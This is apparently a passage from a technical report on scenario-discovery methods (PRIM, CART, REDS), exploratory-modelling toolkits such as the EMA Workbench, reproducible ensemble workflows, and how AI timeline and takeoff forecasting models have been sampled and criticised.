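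PCA-PRIM, which Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2013, rotates the axes before the search. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the runs of interest vary most, and PRIM then looks for boxes along those directions. If the region is a long, tilted rectangle, one rotated box can fit it almost exactly. The method fails on the diamond because points spread evenly over a square vary equally in every direction, so the analysis can't determine how to rotate the axes (own derivation). It also applies a single rotation everywhere, which doesn't help if the boundary bends, and it has difficulty with categorical variables.

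A rotated rule, such as "0.7 × demand + 0.7 × fuel price is above 1", limits a weighted sum, and stakeholders may struggle to use it. If the combination has a meaning, such as demand minus supply, the analyst can keep the rule readable by adding the combination to the data as an extra column and running ordinary PRIM.

Slanted cuts in a decision tree avoid the single rotation, but results from HHCART(D) show that this flexibility may not help much. Four slanted lines would have described the tilted rectangle perfectly, but the algorithm did not find them. It considers only a few directions at each split and picks the best immediate improvement. Its single region for the barbell needed four inequalities, each combining inputs.

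Some researchers instead use logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an interesting outcome changes gradually with the inputs. According to ter Horst and colleagues, the method's advantages and disadvantages compared with PRIM are still unclear.

### Categories and uneven steps

PRIM can remove a thin slice from a continuous input, but from a categorical input it must remove a whole category. Suppose a box has 300 runs, 60 of them interesting. Removing a slice of a continuous input that contains 15 runs, none of them interesting, raises the density from 20% to 21.1%. Removing one of three policy options, which accounts for 100 runs, eight of them interesting, raises it to 26%. Plain PRIM therefore removes the policy option and loses eight interesting runs, while the smaller cut would have lost none (own arithmetic).

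Friedman and Fisher had already suggested other ways to score a cut, such as dividing the rise in density by the number of runs removed. In this example, the slice then scores higher, at 0.070 percentage points per run against 0.060 for the option. Jan Kwakkel and Marc Jaxa-Rozen studied such criteria in 2016 and found that they help when an ensemble mixes different types of input. Their change to the scoring rule is one of the few improvements to PRIM that many analysts use, because it is the default in the EMA Workbench.

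### Searches that get stuck

PRIM makes the best cut at each step, but these cuts may not lead to the best box. In the earlier interaction example, y = (u₁ − ½)(u₂ − ½), if positive values are of interest, the interesting runs fill two opposite quarters of the square. Every slice along an edge is half interesting, just like the whole square, so the first cut depends entirely on chance. CART has the same problem, because no single split changes the share of interesting runs on either side (own derivation). Once PRIM has removed enough from one side, slices along the other input differ in their share of interesting runs, and PRIM can narrow the box to one of the two quarters. A second search can then find the other.

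Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, addressed the problem by generating many boxes. Their method draws a random sample of the runs with replacement, selects a random subset of the inputs, and runs PRIM. It repeats these steps many times, then discards any box that another box matches or beats on both coverage and density.

In the 2019 tests by Arzamasov and Böhm, the ensemble method and ordinary PRIM performed about equally well on average. They scored each method by the area under its coverage-density curve, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 400 runs, the ensemble method scored 42.8 and ordinary PRIM scored 41.3. With 1,600 runs, the scores were 48.3 and 49.1. The ensemble's final boxes were simpler, restricting about three inputs instead of seven or eight, mainly because each search could use only a few inputs.

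Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, argues that PRIM and CART are limited by what they optimise as well as how they search. Analysts want high coverage, high density and few restricted inputs, but PRIM maximises only density and CART minimises only impurity. His alternative searches for good compromises between these three goals from the start.

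### Small samples and REDS

With few runs, PRIM often cuts in the wrong place. Arzamasov and Böhm illustrate this with five inputs, of which only two matter. A run is interesting if x₁ is above 0.6 and x₂ is above 0.8, apart from a few random errors in the labels. With 400 runs, a 5% slice contains 20 runs. In a slice of an irrelevant input, about 8% of runs should be interesting, but an estimate from 20 runs has a typical error of 6 percentage points. PRIM compares ten slices, two for each input, and may easily choose one that looks empty by chance.

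With only 100 runs, nine of which met the two conditions, PRIM restricted inputs that had no effect. It also stopped when the box reached the minimum of 20 runs, so at least 11 runs in the box did not meet both conditions.

REDS (Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios) uses a surrogate model to supply more data. The analyst trains a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the existing runs. The forest then labels many new, uniformly spread points, and PRIM searches those instead of the original runs. In the five-input example, labelling 100,000 new points reduced the typical error for the slice from 6 percentage points to 1.4.

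In 2019 Arzamasov and Böhm tested the method on 32 mathematical functions and a simulation of an electricity grid, repeating each test 50 times. The table shows the averages for the version in which the forest labels each new point 0 or 1. Consistency is the volume shared by two boxes found from different samples of the same model, divided by the volume they cover together. The last row uses only the 19 functions with irrelevant inputs.

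| | PRIM, 400 runs | PRIM, 1,600 runs | REDS, 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the last box | 81.1% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| Area under the coverage-density curve | 41.3 | 49.1 | 48.7 |
| Consistency | 42.6% | 47.2% | 53.3% |
| Irrelevant inputs restricted | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

REDS did about as well with 400 runs as PRIM did with 1,600, hence the 2019 claim that REDS needs 75% fewer runs on average. In the 2021 version, Arzamasov and Böhm give a more cautious figure of 50% to 75%, depending on the measure of quality. REDS's advantage shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 1,600 runs each, the density was 95.2% for REDS and 91.1% for PRIM.

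Even with 1,600 runs, two PRIM boxes from the same model shared on average less than half of their combined volume. These were the last and smallest boxes in each series, and boxes from earlier in the series would probably vary less. Still, analysts should treat any reported limit, such as "above 150", as approximate.

Sample-size rules are of little help here. Torres Lahoz and colleagues cite a measure, J = n^(1/k) for n runs and k inputs, which gives the number of levels per input in a grid of the same size. The suggested minimum for J is between 1.5 and 3, which for nine inputs means anywhere from 38 to 19,683 runs (own arithmetic). They also propose adding runs in or near the boxes already found, rather than enlarging the whole ensemble.

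A box found with REDS describes the random forest, which may have smoothed over a sharp or isolated feature of the real model. The analyst can check this by running the model at new points inside the box. If 60% of 50 new runs are of interest, the standard error of the density is about 7 percentage points (own arithmetic), which is usually small enough to reveal a box whose density is high only in the forest's predictions. The analyst also needs new runs outside the box to check its coverage, because the forest would have labelled points in any interesting region it missed as uninteresting.

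## Open-source toolkits and reproducible workflows

Software for exploratory ensembles records which inputs vary, over what ranges, and which outcomes to save. It then generates a design, runs the model at every design point, stores each run's inputs with its outputs, and helps the analyst search the results. An analyst can do all of this with a short script for a small model, but a toolkit saves more work when the model runs in another program or needs many processors.

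### A lake study in the EMA Workbench

The Exploratory Modeling and Analysis (EMA) Workbench is a Python library that Jan Kwakkel of Delft University of Technology has developed since 2010. Kwakkel demonstrated it on the lake problem, which he wrote as an ordinary Python function before declaring which inputs the workbench should vary and which outcomes it should save. An input can be a real number, an integer or a category, and an outcome can be a single number or a time series.

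The study had five uncertain inputs, all real numbers. The levers were the town's annual phosphorus releases. The outcomes were average pollution, economic benefit, the share of years in which the release changed little, and the share of years with pollution below the critical level. Because natural inflows to the lake vary randomly, Kwakkel repeated each run 150 times and averaged the results.

He drew four release policies at random and asked for 1,000 scenarios, which the workbench samples with a Latin hypercube by default. It ran every policy in every scenario, with 150 lakes per run, for a total of 4,000 runs and 600,000 simulated lakes (own arithmetic). Averaging over the 150 lakes hides cases in which only some of them became polluted.

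In EMA Workbench, an evaluator carries out the runs one after another, on several processors of one machine, or on a cluster. In the current tutorial, nine processes completed 5,000 runs of a lake model in about 20 seconds. If each run took an hour, the same nine processes would need about 23 days (5,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 556 hours).

Many models are not Python functions, so the workbench has connectors to Vensim (for models of stocks and feedbacks), NetLogo (for simulating individual agents) and Excel. Analysts can therefore explore an existing model without rewriting it. In simple cases they only have to list the inputs, their ranges and the outcomes.

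The workbench returns the inputs and outcomes separately, in the same order. An analyst who sorts or filters one must do the same to the other. One command saves both as CSV files, along with files that describe the data.

Kwakkel analysed the results with PRIM and feature scoring. Feature scoring fits many randomised decision trees and scores each input by how much it helps them predict an outcome. The loss rate scored 0.89 and the sediment input 0.07 for the phosphorus level at the end of the simulation. The current tutorial uses a slightly different lake model and scores the inputs against a yes-or-no label, whether pollution stays below 0.8. The loss rate scores 0.50 and the sediment input 0.30 for this label. The sediment input matters more for the label than for the phosphorus level, probably because lakes stay clean mainly when both inputs are high.

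### Other toolkits

The closest alternative in Python is Rhodium. According to *Rhodium* (2020), it combines optimization, scenario discovery, sensitivity analysis and plotting, and works with models in Python, C, C++, Fortran, R and Excel. It is mainly used for many-objective robust decision making, in which an optimizer proposes policies that balance several goals and the analyst then tests them across many futures.

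OpenMORDM supports the same approach in R and lets users compare different definitions of robustness. *An Open Source Framework for Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* also demonstrates it on the lake problem. Kwakkel judged that OpenMORDM has better interactive plots than the workbench, but that the workbench is better for designing and running experiments.

| Tool | Language | Main use |
|---|---|---|
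| EMA Workbench | Python | Complete studies, including models in Vensim, NetLogo and Excel |
| Rhodium | Python | Searching for policies and testing them |
| OpenMORDM | R | The same, with interactive plots |
| TMIP-EMAT | Python | Complete studies of transport models |
| SALib | Python | Designs and indices for sensitivity analysis |
| SciPy's quasi-Monte Carlo module | Python | Generating Latin hypercubes, Sobol and Halton points |
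| lhs, DiceDesign | R | Generating random and optimized Latin hypercubes |
| sdtoolkit | R | PRIM with Bryant and Lempert's tests |
| rpart, randomForest | R | Decision trees and random forests |

The larger packages often use the specialised ones. Both the workbench and Rhodium use SALib for sensitivity analysis, and the workbench now builds its samplers on SciPy. *Tutorial 07* for WAVES, a workflow tool developed at Los Alamos, also uses SciPy to generate its Sobol points.

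The same sampler name can mean different things in different tools. TMIP-EMAT's *Experimental Designs* describes a default Latin hypercube that follows any probability distributions and correlations the analyst has defined. Even coverage requires a separate option, the "uniform" Latin hypercube, which ignores both.

The workbench is active. EMA Workbench (2026) dates version 3.0 to 12 March 2026, and piwheels' *ema-workbench* dates the previous version, 2.5.3, to April 2025. EMA Workbench's *Alternative packages* claims that the workbench can do basically everything Rhodium and its sister libraries can, and describes their PRIM code as a "very dated" copy of the workbench's own. This is a developer's view of a competitor, so comparing their release histories would help anyone choosing between the two. The version of sdtoolkit that Kwakkel cited dates from 2014.

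### A documented workflow for GCAM

The JGCRI guide for the climate and energy model GCAM covers a study from design to storage. JGCRI recommends starting with a scenario matrix, a table with one row for each uncertain input. Each row lists the number of settings, a plain description, the files needed, the technical change in the model, and the sources. Other researchers can then trace each setting to its justification.

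The matrix also lets the team calculate the ensemble's size before booking computing time. The guide's own example wrongly equates the size of a design that has ten inputs at two settings each with that of one that has four inputs at five settings each. The first needs 1,024 runs and the second needs 625 (own arithmetic).

JGCRI's *Running an experiment* advises analysts to change each input alone and compare the results with earlier work before running the full ensemble. Such runs cover too little of the input space for exploration, but they quickly reveal inputs that are unused or read incorrectly. TMIP-EMAT generates these runs automatically for the same purpose.

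A script can then write a configuration file for each run. The order of the model's input files in this file can affect the results, so the team should preserve that order. The guide suggests putting the run's name in the file name and limiting each folder to 100 to 200 output databases. The 33,750 runs of the ensemble by Lamontagne and colleagues would need 169 to 338 folders (own arithmetic). The Python package pygcam automates much of the set-up, running and data extraction.

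GCAM can write a database even when some periods of the simulation have failed, so the number of finished databases can overstate progress. The guide therefore tells analysts to search the logs, group the errors by type, and rerun the failed simulations in each group with a suitable fix. If a market did not reach a solution, allowing the solver more iterations may be enough. If all the failed runs share a setting, the team may have implemented it wrongly, or the combination of settings may be infeasible.

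According to the guide, it is enough to keep the added input files and the script that creates the configurations for small and reliable ensembles. Another team can use these to rerun the ensemble only if it has the same version of GCAM, but the guide's storage advice does not mention this requirement. Publishing the full databases lets others study outputs that the original team did not need. Extracting a few outputs after each run and deleting the database saves a lot of space but prevents this.

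Teams should also define the word "scenario". In GCAM, it means a single model run, while JGCRI's *Analysis* reserves it for a group of runs with similar inputs and outcomes. In the EMA Workbench, it means one set of values for the uncertain inputs.

### Runs that disappear

Deleting crashed runs without checking their inputs may leave a hole in the design where conditions are hardest for the model to simulate. Suppose a 1,000-run design has two inputs, and the model crashes whenever both are in the top fifth of their ranges, which loses about 40 runs. If a policy fails whenever both inputs are above 0.7, it should fail in about 90 runs, but only 50 of these finish. The measured failure rate is then 50 out of 960, or 5.2%, instead of the true 9% (own arithmetic).

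Checking one input at a time barely reveals the gap left by the crashed runs, because the top fifth of each input's range still contains about 160 of its 200 runs. PRIM would correctly find that the policy fails when both inputs are above 0.7. But it would find the same rule if the policy succeeded throughout the crashed corner, because no run finished there.

It is better to keep every planned point in the table and give each one a status. *Debugging simulation failures*, from the documentation of the simulation package AMICI, illustrates this with an example in which three of six simulations succeed, one stops at its step limit, and two never start. The two that never started are not evidence that the model fails at those inputs, so an analyst should not count them as crashes.

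According to EMA Workbench's *ema_exceptions*, the workbench has an error type that can carry both the message and the inputs of a failed run. The analyst can then label crashes as the runs of interest and use PRIM or CART to find where in the input space they occur. The analyst can also bound the failure rate by counting all missing runs first as successes and then as failures, which gives a range of 5% to 9% in the two-input example.

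Rerunning the crashed points with different solver settings can fill the gap they left in the design. The team should record which runs used the new settings, and repeat some successful runs with the new settings to check that the results stay the same.

### Defaults that change

An unedited script can give different results after a software update. EMA Workbench's *Changelog* describes version 3.0 as backward incompatible. The developers rebuilt the samplers on SciPy's module, so the same seed may now produce different points. They also removed PRIM's density threshold, which had excluded the second box in the renewable energy case.

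Earlier updates made less visible changes. Version 2.2.0 changed how many inputs the feature-scoring random forest considers at each split, and version 2.3.0 replaced the SALib sampler for Sobol designs. Version 2.4.0 fixed an error that let PRIM modify the table of inputs it was analysing. Version 2.4.1 fixed the loading of saved results, which had not restored data types properly and so could have turned numbered categories into ordinary numbers.

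Two editions of the EMA Workbench lake tutorial show how hard it is to trace a difference afterwards. Both sample the same ranges with 1,000 scenarios and five policies, and the runs of interest in both are those with pollution below 0.8. The lake results quoted in earlier sections come from the older edition, for version 2.2.0.

| | Version 2.2.0 | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of interest | 510 | 479 |
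| Lower limit, loss rate | 0.363 | 0.378 |
| Lower limit, sediment input | 3.49 | 3.26 |
| Coverage | 79% | 88% |
| Density | 79% | 82% |

The count of 479 is calculated from the reported coverage (own arithmetic). Chance alone could explain the difference of 31 runs, since its standard error would be about 67 if the scenarios were independent random points (own arithmetic). But neither edition sets a random seed, so readers cannot tell how much of the change in the limits comes from new points and how much from new software.

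The log in the current edition also contains an obvious error, a count of 12,497,500 runs of interest among 5,000 runs. That number is the sum of the row numbers from 0 to 4,999 (own arithmetic), so the program probably added up row numbers instead of labels. The coverage and density look normal, but a team that copied the count would publish the error.

### What another team needs

Moallemi and colleagues reviewed exploratory studies and found that few explain their design choices, which suggests that readers often cannot rebuild an ensemble from the article alone. They examined how the studies describe their designs, which is a weaker test than trying to rerun the studies.

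| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version of the code and every fixed value |
| Inputs | Ranges, scales and constraints, with the reason for each |
| Design | Sampler, options such as scrambling or optimization, seed, software version, and the points themselves |
| Chance within the model | The number of repeats and the seed of each |
| Failed runs | Inputs, error message, and any settings changed for a rerun |
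| Labels | The output, the cut-off, and whether the analyst averaged repeats first |
| Analysis | Software version, PRIM's peel size and minimum box size, the box chosen, and any seeds |
| Results | The raw outputs of all runs, before labelling |

Fixed values are easy to overlook. The town's benefit from polluting depends on a constant that is 0.04 in Kwakkel's article but 0.41 in the workbench tutorial. Without the code, a reader cannot tell whether the difference is intentional or a misprint.

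Articles also need to say whether the figure they report is the number of scenarios requested or the number of runs, since the two can differ. In the current tutorial, a request for 1,024 Sobol scenarios produces 12,288 runs, because SALib's design for five inputs multiplies the requested number by 12 to estimate interactions between pairs of inputs.

A workflow may need more than one random seed to be reproducible. The lake tutorial generates its scenarios, policies and natural inflows at random. In the model code shown in EMA Workbench's *General Introduction*, the inflow seed is empty by default, so the results would still differ slightly each time even if the design were fixed. Giving every run the same inflow seed makes the results repeatable. For separate repeats, the analyst needs a list of seeds. The migration guide for Mesa, a Python library for agent-based models, shows how to generate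 five seeds from a single starting number and pass them to the model.

A recorded seed reproduces a design only with the right software. NVIDIA's *Space-filling sweeps (Sobol, Latin Hypercube)*, from the documentation of a benchmarking tool, guarantees identical points only for the same seed and SciPy version. The tool therefore saves the sampler, its options, the seed and all the sampled values in one file with every study. Saving the points is safest, because another team can then reuse them without the original sampler. OpenMOLE, another open-source platform for exploring models, can read such a design from a CSV file.

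## How AI timeline and takeoff models have been sampled so far

AI timeline models estimate when AI will reach a stated capability, and AI takeoff models estimate how fast capability grows from there. The models described below all use Monte Carlo sampling, with input distributions based on their developers' own beliefs.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. One important input is the effective compute needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can. Davidson's median estimate was about 10³⁶ arithmetic operations using 2022 algorithms. Another important input is the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of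 tasks and automating all of them.

As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the tasks in AI software and hardware research. The share of tasks automated and the computing power available to run experiments and AI workers determine how much research gets done. A growth equation from economics is used to calculate how much this research improves software efficiency, which raises effective compute and leads to more automation.

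The research organisation Epoch AI ran 10,000 samples of the inputs for Davidson and summarised them in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The table shows two of the outputs.

| Percentile | Year of AGI | Years from 20% to 100% automation of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029 | 0.8 |
| 20th | 2032 | 1.2 |
| 50th | 2043 | 2.9 |
| 80th | 2070 | 7.6 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 |

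Each column is sorted separately, so a row does not describe a single run, and the table cannot show whether early AGI tends to come with fast automation.

With 10,000 independent samples, the sampling error of the median year is less than half a year (own arithmetic), so the choice of inputs matters far more. A single run with Davidson's chosen settings gave AGI in 2040, three years before the Monte Carlo median, because central inputs need not produce the median output in a nonlinear model.

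Epoch AI also ran an "aggressive" version, which changed only the distribution for the compute needed to automate all tasks. On another page, it ranked the inputs by importance using what it called a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), putting the newer data into his model without changing its equations moves the median about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

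Epoch AI's later model, GATE, sets the compute requirement for AGI in a similar way and adds feedback from the wider economy to AI progress. With every input at its median, it projected AGI in 2034. The AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor GATE's developers claim to model well what happens after AI research is fully automated.

### A fixed input in the AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of its supporting timeline models extrapolated AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The horizon started at 15 minutes for 80% reliability, and the first doubling took 4.5 months. In the model, a superhuman coder arrived once the horizon passed a threshold, with the date adjusted for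 AI speeding up research.

The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about the same to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In the second version, n doublings take

t = T₀(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1,

where T₀ is the first doubling time. However large n becomes, t stays below 10T₀, or 45 months, when the horizon becomes infinite.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticised this model in 2025. He objected that the date when the horizon becomes infinite does not depend on its starting length. Even a horizon that starts at one nanosecond would pass a trillion-year threshold before the end of 2029. He also saw no good evidence for this curve, which is one of many that grow faster than exponentially.

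He also found that the Monte Carlo simulation left out important uncertainty because it sampled the first doubling time but fixed the reduction at 10% and the starting horizon at 15 minutes. With a 10% reduction, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. That would change to 90 months with a 5% reduction and 30 months with a 15% reduction (own arithmetic). More runs could not have revealed this sensitivity without varying the reduction.

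The shape of the curve also changes how much the other inputs matter. One forecaster set the threshold for a superhuman coder at 1.5 months of human work, and another set it at 10 years. I calculated the figures in the table using 2,000 working hours a year and left out the speed-up from AI research.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
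| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Changing the threshold moves the date by 28 months on the first curve and by 8 on the second. An analyst who tested the threshold on only one curve would misjudge its importance.

Eli Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They wrote that the model would ideally include uncertainty about which function to use. But they defended modelling important effects for which data do not yet exist, and still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 lower without the accelerating curve, but still above 10%. A newer version of the model already treated the 10% reduction as uncertain.

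### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group released a new model with three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, which could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The second ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace the company's human researchers too, and the third ends with superintelligence.

The model tracks effective compute E, the product of training compute C and software efficiency S. The share of coding tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of E. Coding labour and computing power combine into a rate of experiments. Each limits how much the other can add. Multiplying this rate by "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, gives research effort, and software efficiency then grows according to

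S′ = S^(1−β) · (research effort).

A larger β means that progress becomes harder more quickly as software improves.

Thomas Kwa of METR counted 33 parameters in the model. Each forecaster chooses distributions for them, and the program samples from these. The developers assumed that the parameters governing progress in coding and in research taste are correlated. Only some of the values are based on data, and the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

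With median parameters, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the accelerating version of the old model. The developers attributed about one year of the delay each to new parameter estimates and to slower expected growth in compute and labour. About two more years came from a smaller effect of early research automation, partly due to a bug fix, and about one year came from including the compute needed for experiments. More than half of the delay therefore came from changes to the model's structure and code, an effect that Monte Carlo sampling of the old model's parameters would not have revealed.

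The forecasters also use their own judgement to adjust the model's output. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

### The parameter that moves the date by two decades

The developers published a basic sensitivity analysis, in which the arrival date of the Automated Coder depends mainly on three parameters: the current doubling time of the time horizon, the horizon an Automated Coder needs, and the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which determines whether later doublings get easier. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves.

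Some parameters matter partly because their ranges are wide. For example, the parameter that sets how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour has a 90% interval of 2 to 201.

Kwa found that changing the growth factor alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A growth factor of 1 makes each doubling of the time horizon equally hard, so the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. At that value, Kwa got 2049, a reader using the model's website got 2042, and Kokotajlo, keeping his other settings, got 2034. These runs may have used different versions of the model as well as different settings, but the 15-year spread suggests that the growth factor's effect depends heavily on the other parameters.

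Kokotajlo tested one such combination. With his preferred accelerating curve, the Automated Coder arrived in 2029. Switching to an exponential curve delayed it by five years, but then shortening the doubling time to about four months brought it back to 2030. He did not report the fourth combination, the accelerating curve with the shorter doubling time, so readers cannot tell from his figures how much the effect of one parameter depends on the other.

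### Three updates in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. At a constant four-month doubling time, that change brings the date forward by about six months (own arithmetic).

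In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest form, uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, so the wait is

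D · log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1)),

where U₀ is the uplift today and U* the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder.

Kokotajlo's medians were U₀ = 2, U* = 20 and D = 5 months, which give a wait of 21 months. But current uplift (U₀) is hard to measure. Based on a METR experiment, he treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic employees gave an average of 4. Using these values for U₀ changes the wait to 44 and 13 months respectively (own arithmetic).

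The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. The forecasters acknowledged possible unconscious bias, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters. The main forecast is a weighted mixture of the methods, but the website also shows each one separately.

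The AI Futures Project also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier forecasts were unclear about this, so part of any change since then may come from the new assumption.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the forecasts again on 10 November. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who had been the most bullish, had previously given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

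The revision followed a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (range 1.2 to 2.4, own arithmetic). Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary.

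Other commentators disagreed with the new forecast. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued from OpenAI and Google data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He wrote that the 80% reliability horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. If he is right, the problem is using benchmark horizons as an input at all, and varying their doubling time would not fix it.

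### Kwa's smaller model

Kwa's simpler alternative is the METR model used earlier to compare sampling scales. He published it in February 2026, after about 15 hours of work. It has eight parameters and predicts when AI will automate 99% of AI research and development. He wrote it as two equations:

S′(t) = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f(t) = σ(v(log(CS) − log E_hac))

Here f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, L is human labour, C is compute and S is software efficiency. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and E_hac is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. People work only on tasks that AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour available for each remaining task.

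| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share automated in January 2026, f | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further progress, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour, L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute, C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; annual growth then slows from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

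Five of the eight inputs have ranges. Kwa sampled these independently from the triangular distributions mentioned earlier, and called the values educated guesses.

In the equations, 1/v matters so much because going from 50% to 99% automation takes a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, but a 240-million-fold increase if it is 4.2. Labour has less influence because α is at most 0.35, so multiplying the labour on each remaining task by 100 speeds up software progress by a factor of only 1.6 to 5 (own arithmetic).

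Kwa gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 in his list of observations. In most simulations, software became between 1,000 and 10 million times more efficient by 2035. His graphs show 40 trajectories. If the median came from the same 40, its 95% confidence interval would run from the 14th earliest date to the 27th. In a sample of that size, an outcome with a 5% probability would have a 13% chance of never appearing (own arithmetic).

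In his sensitivity analysis, Kwa fixed one parameter at a time, sampled the rest from their distributions, and plotted the median date against the fixed value. High β and high 1/v delayed automation most, and the other parameters had modest effects. The median was still in 2034 with β fixed at 0.9, and it reached 2036 only when 1/v exceeded 3.6.

This improves on the one-at-a-time method because each point on the plot averages over many combinations. It shows roughly the same thing as the single-input terms in Stein's split of a model's output, with medians in place of means. But it cannot show interactions. Kwa concluded that dates after 2036 would require both high β and high 1/v, a combination that his plots did not test directly. His result for 1/v suggests that a value above 3.6 could be enough without an unusually high β. With a triangular distribution that peaks in the middle of the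 range, about 10% of runs would exceed 3.6 (own arithmetic).

Kwa also wrote that any reasonable timeline model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. He based this on trying variations of the AI Futures Model by hand, so the evidence for the claim is limited to that informal search.

Kwa's simulations did not vary some important assumptions, including the shape of the automation curve and the future growth of compute. A reader found that both made a large difference, while adding bottlenecks to the model delayed automation by perhaps two years, less than he had expected. One of the AI Futures Model's developers thought the forecast gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the forecast. Kwa thought the model probably could not be tested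 against past data, because AI had automated little research before 2025.

### Steps towards scenario discovery

The AI Futures Project has done one analysis of its simulations that resembles scenario discovery. Among the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% had a takeoff parameter at least as aggressive as the old model's median, compared with 17% of all simulations. Early arrival and fast takeoff therefore tend to occur together.

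Part of this link comes from the model's equations, since some parameters strengthen automation both before and after the superhuman coder. The rest comes from the correlations the developers imposed on the inputs. Repeating the runs with independent inputs would separate the two effects. This matters because Kokotajlo doubts the link. He suspects a late superhuman coder could lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then.

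Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, reweighted completed runs in the August update. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he thought too confident. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, weighted each simulation to match his revised distribution, and used the weighted runs to estimate new dates for AI that outperforms top experts. If he had set the weights using only those two dates, the effective sample size would have fallen by about 10% (own arithmetic). He based the weights on an output, whereas the weighting method described earlier starts from beliefs about the inputs.

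Kwa's note, the August update to the AI Futures Model, and Epoch AI's account of the Full Takeoff Model do not mention space-filling designs, variance-based sensitivity indices, or rule searches with PRIM or CART, though such work may exist elsewhere.

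## Adaptive sampling to locate regime boundaries

A regime boundary is the surface in input space where a model's behaviour changes qualitatively, for example from slowing to accelerating growth. A space-filling design spreads its runs over the whole input space, so most of them lie far from any boundary. In adaptive sampling, the analyst uses the results so far to choose each new run, and can therefore concentrate runs near the boundary. For some growth models, the analyst can derive the boundary from the equations instead of searching for it.

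### Why fixed designs locate boundaries poorly

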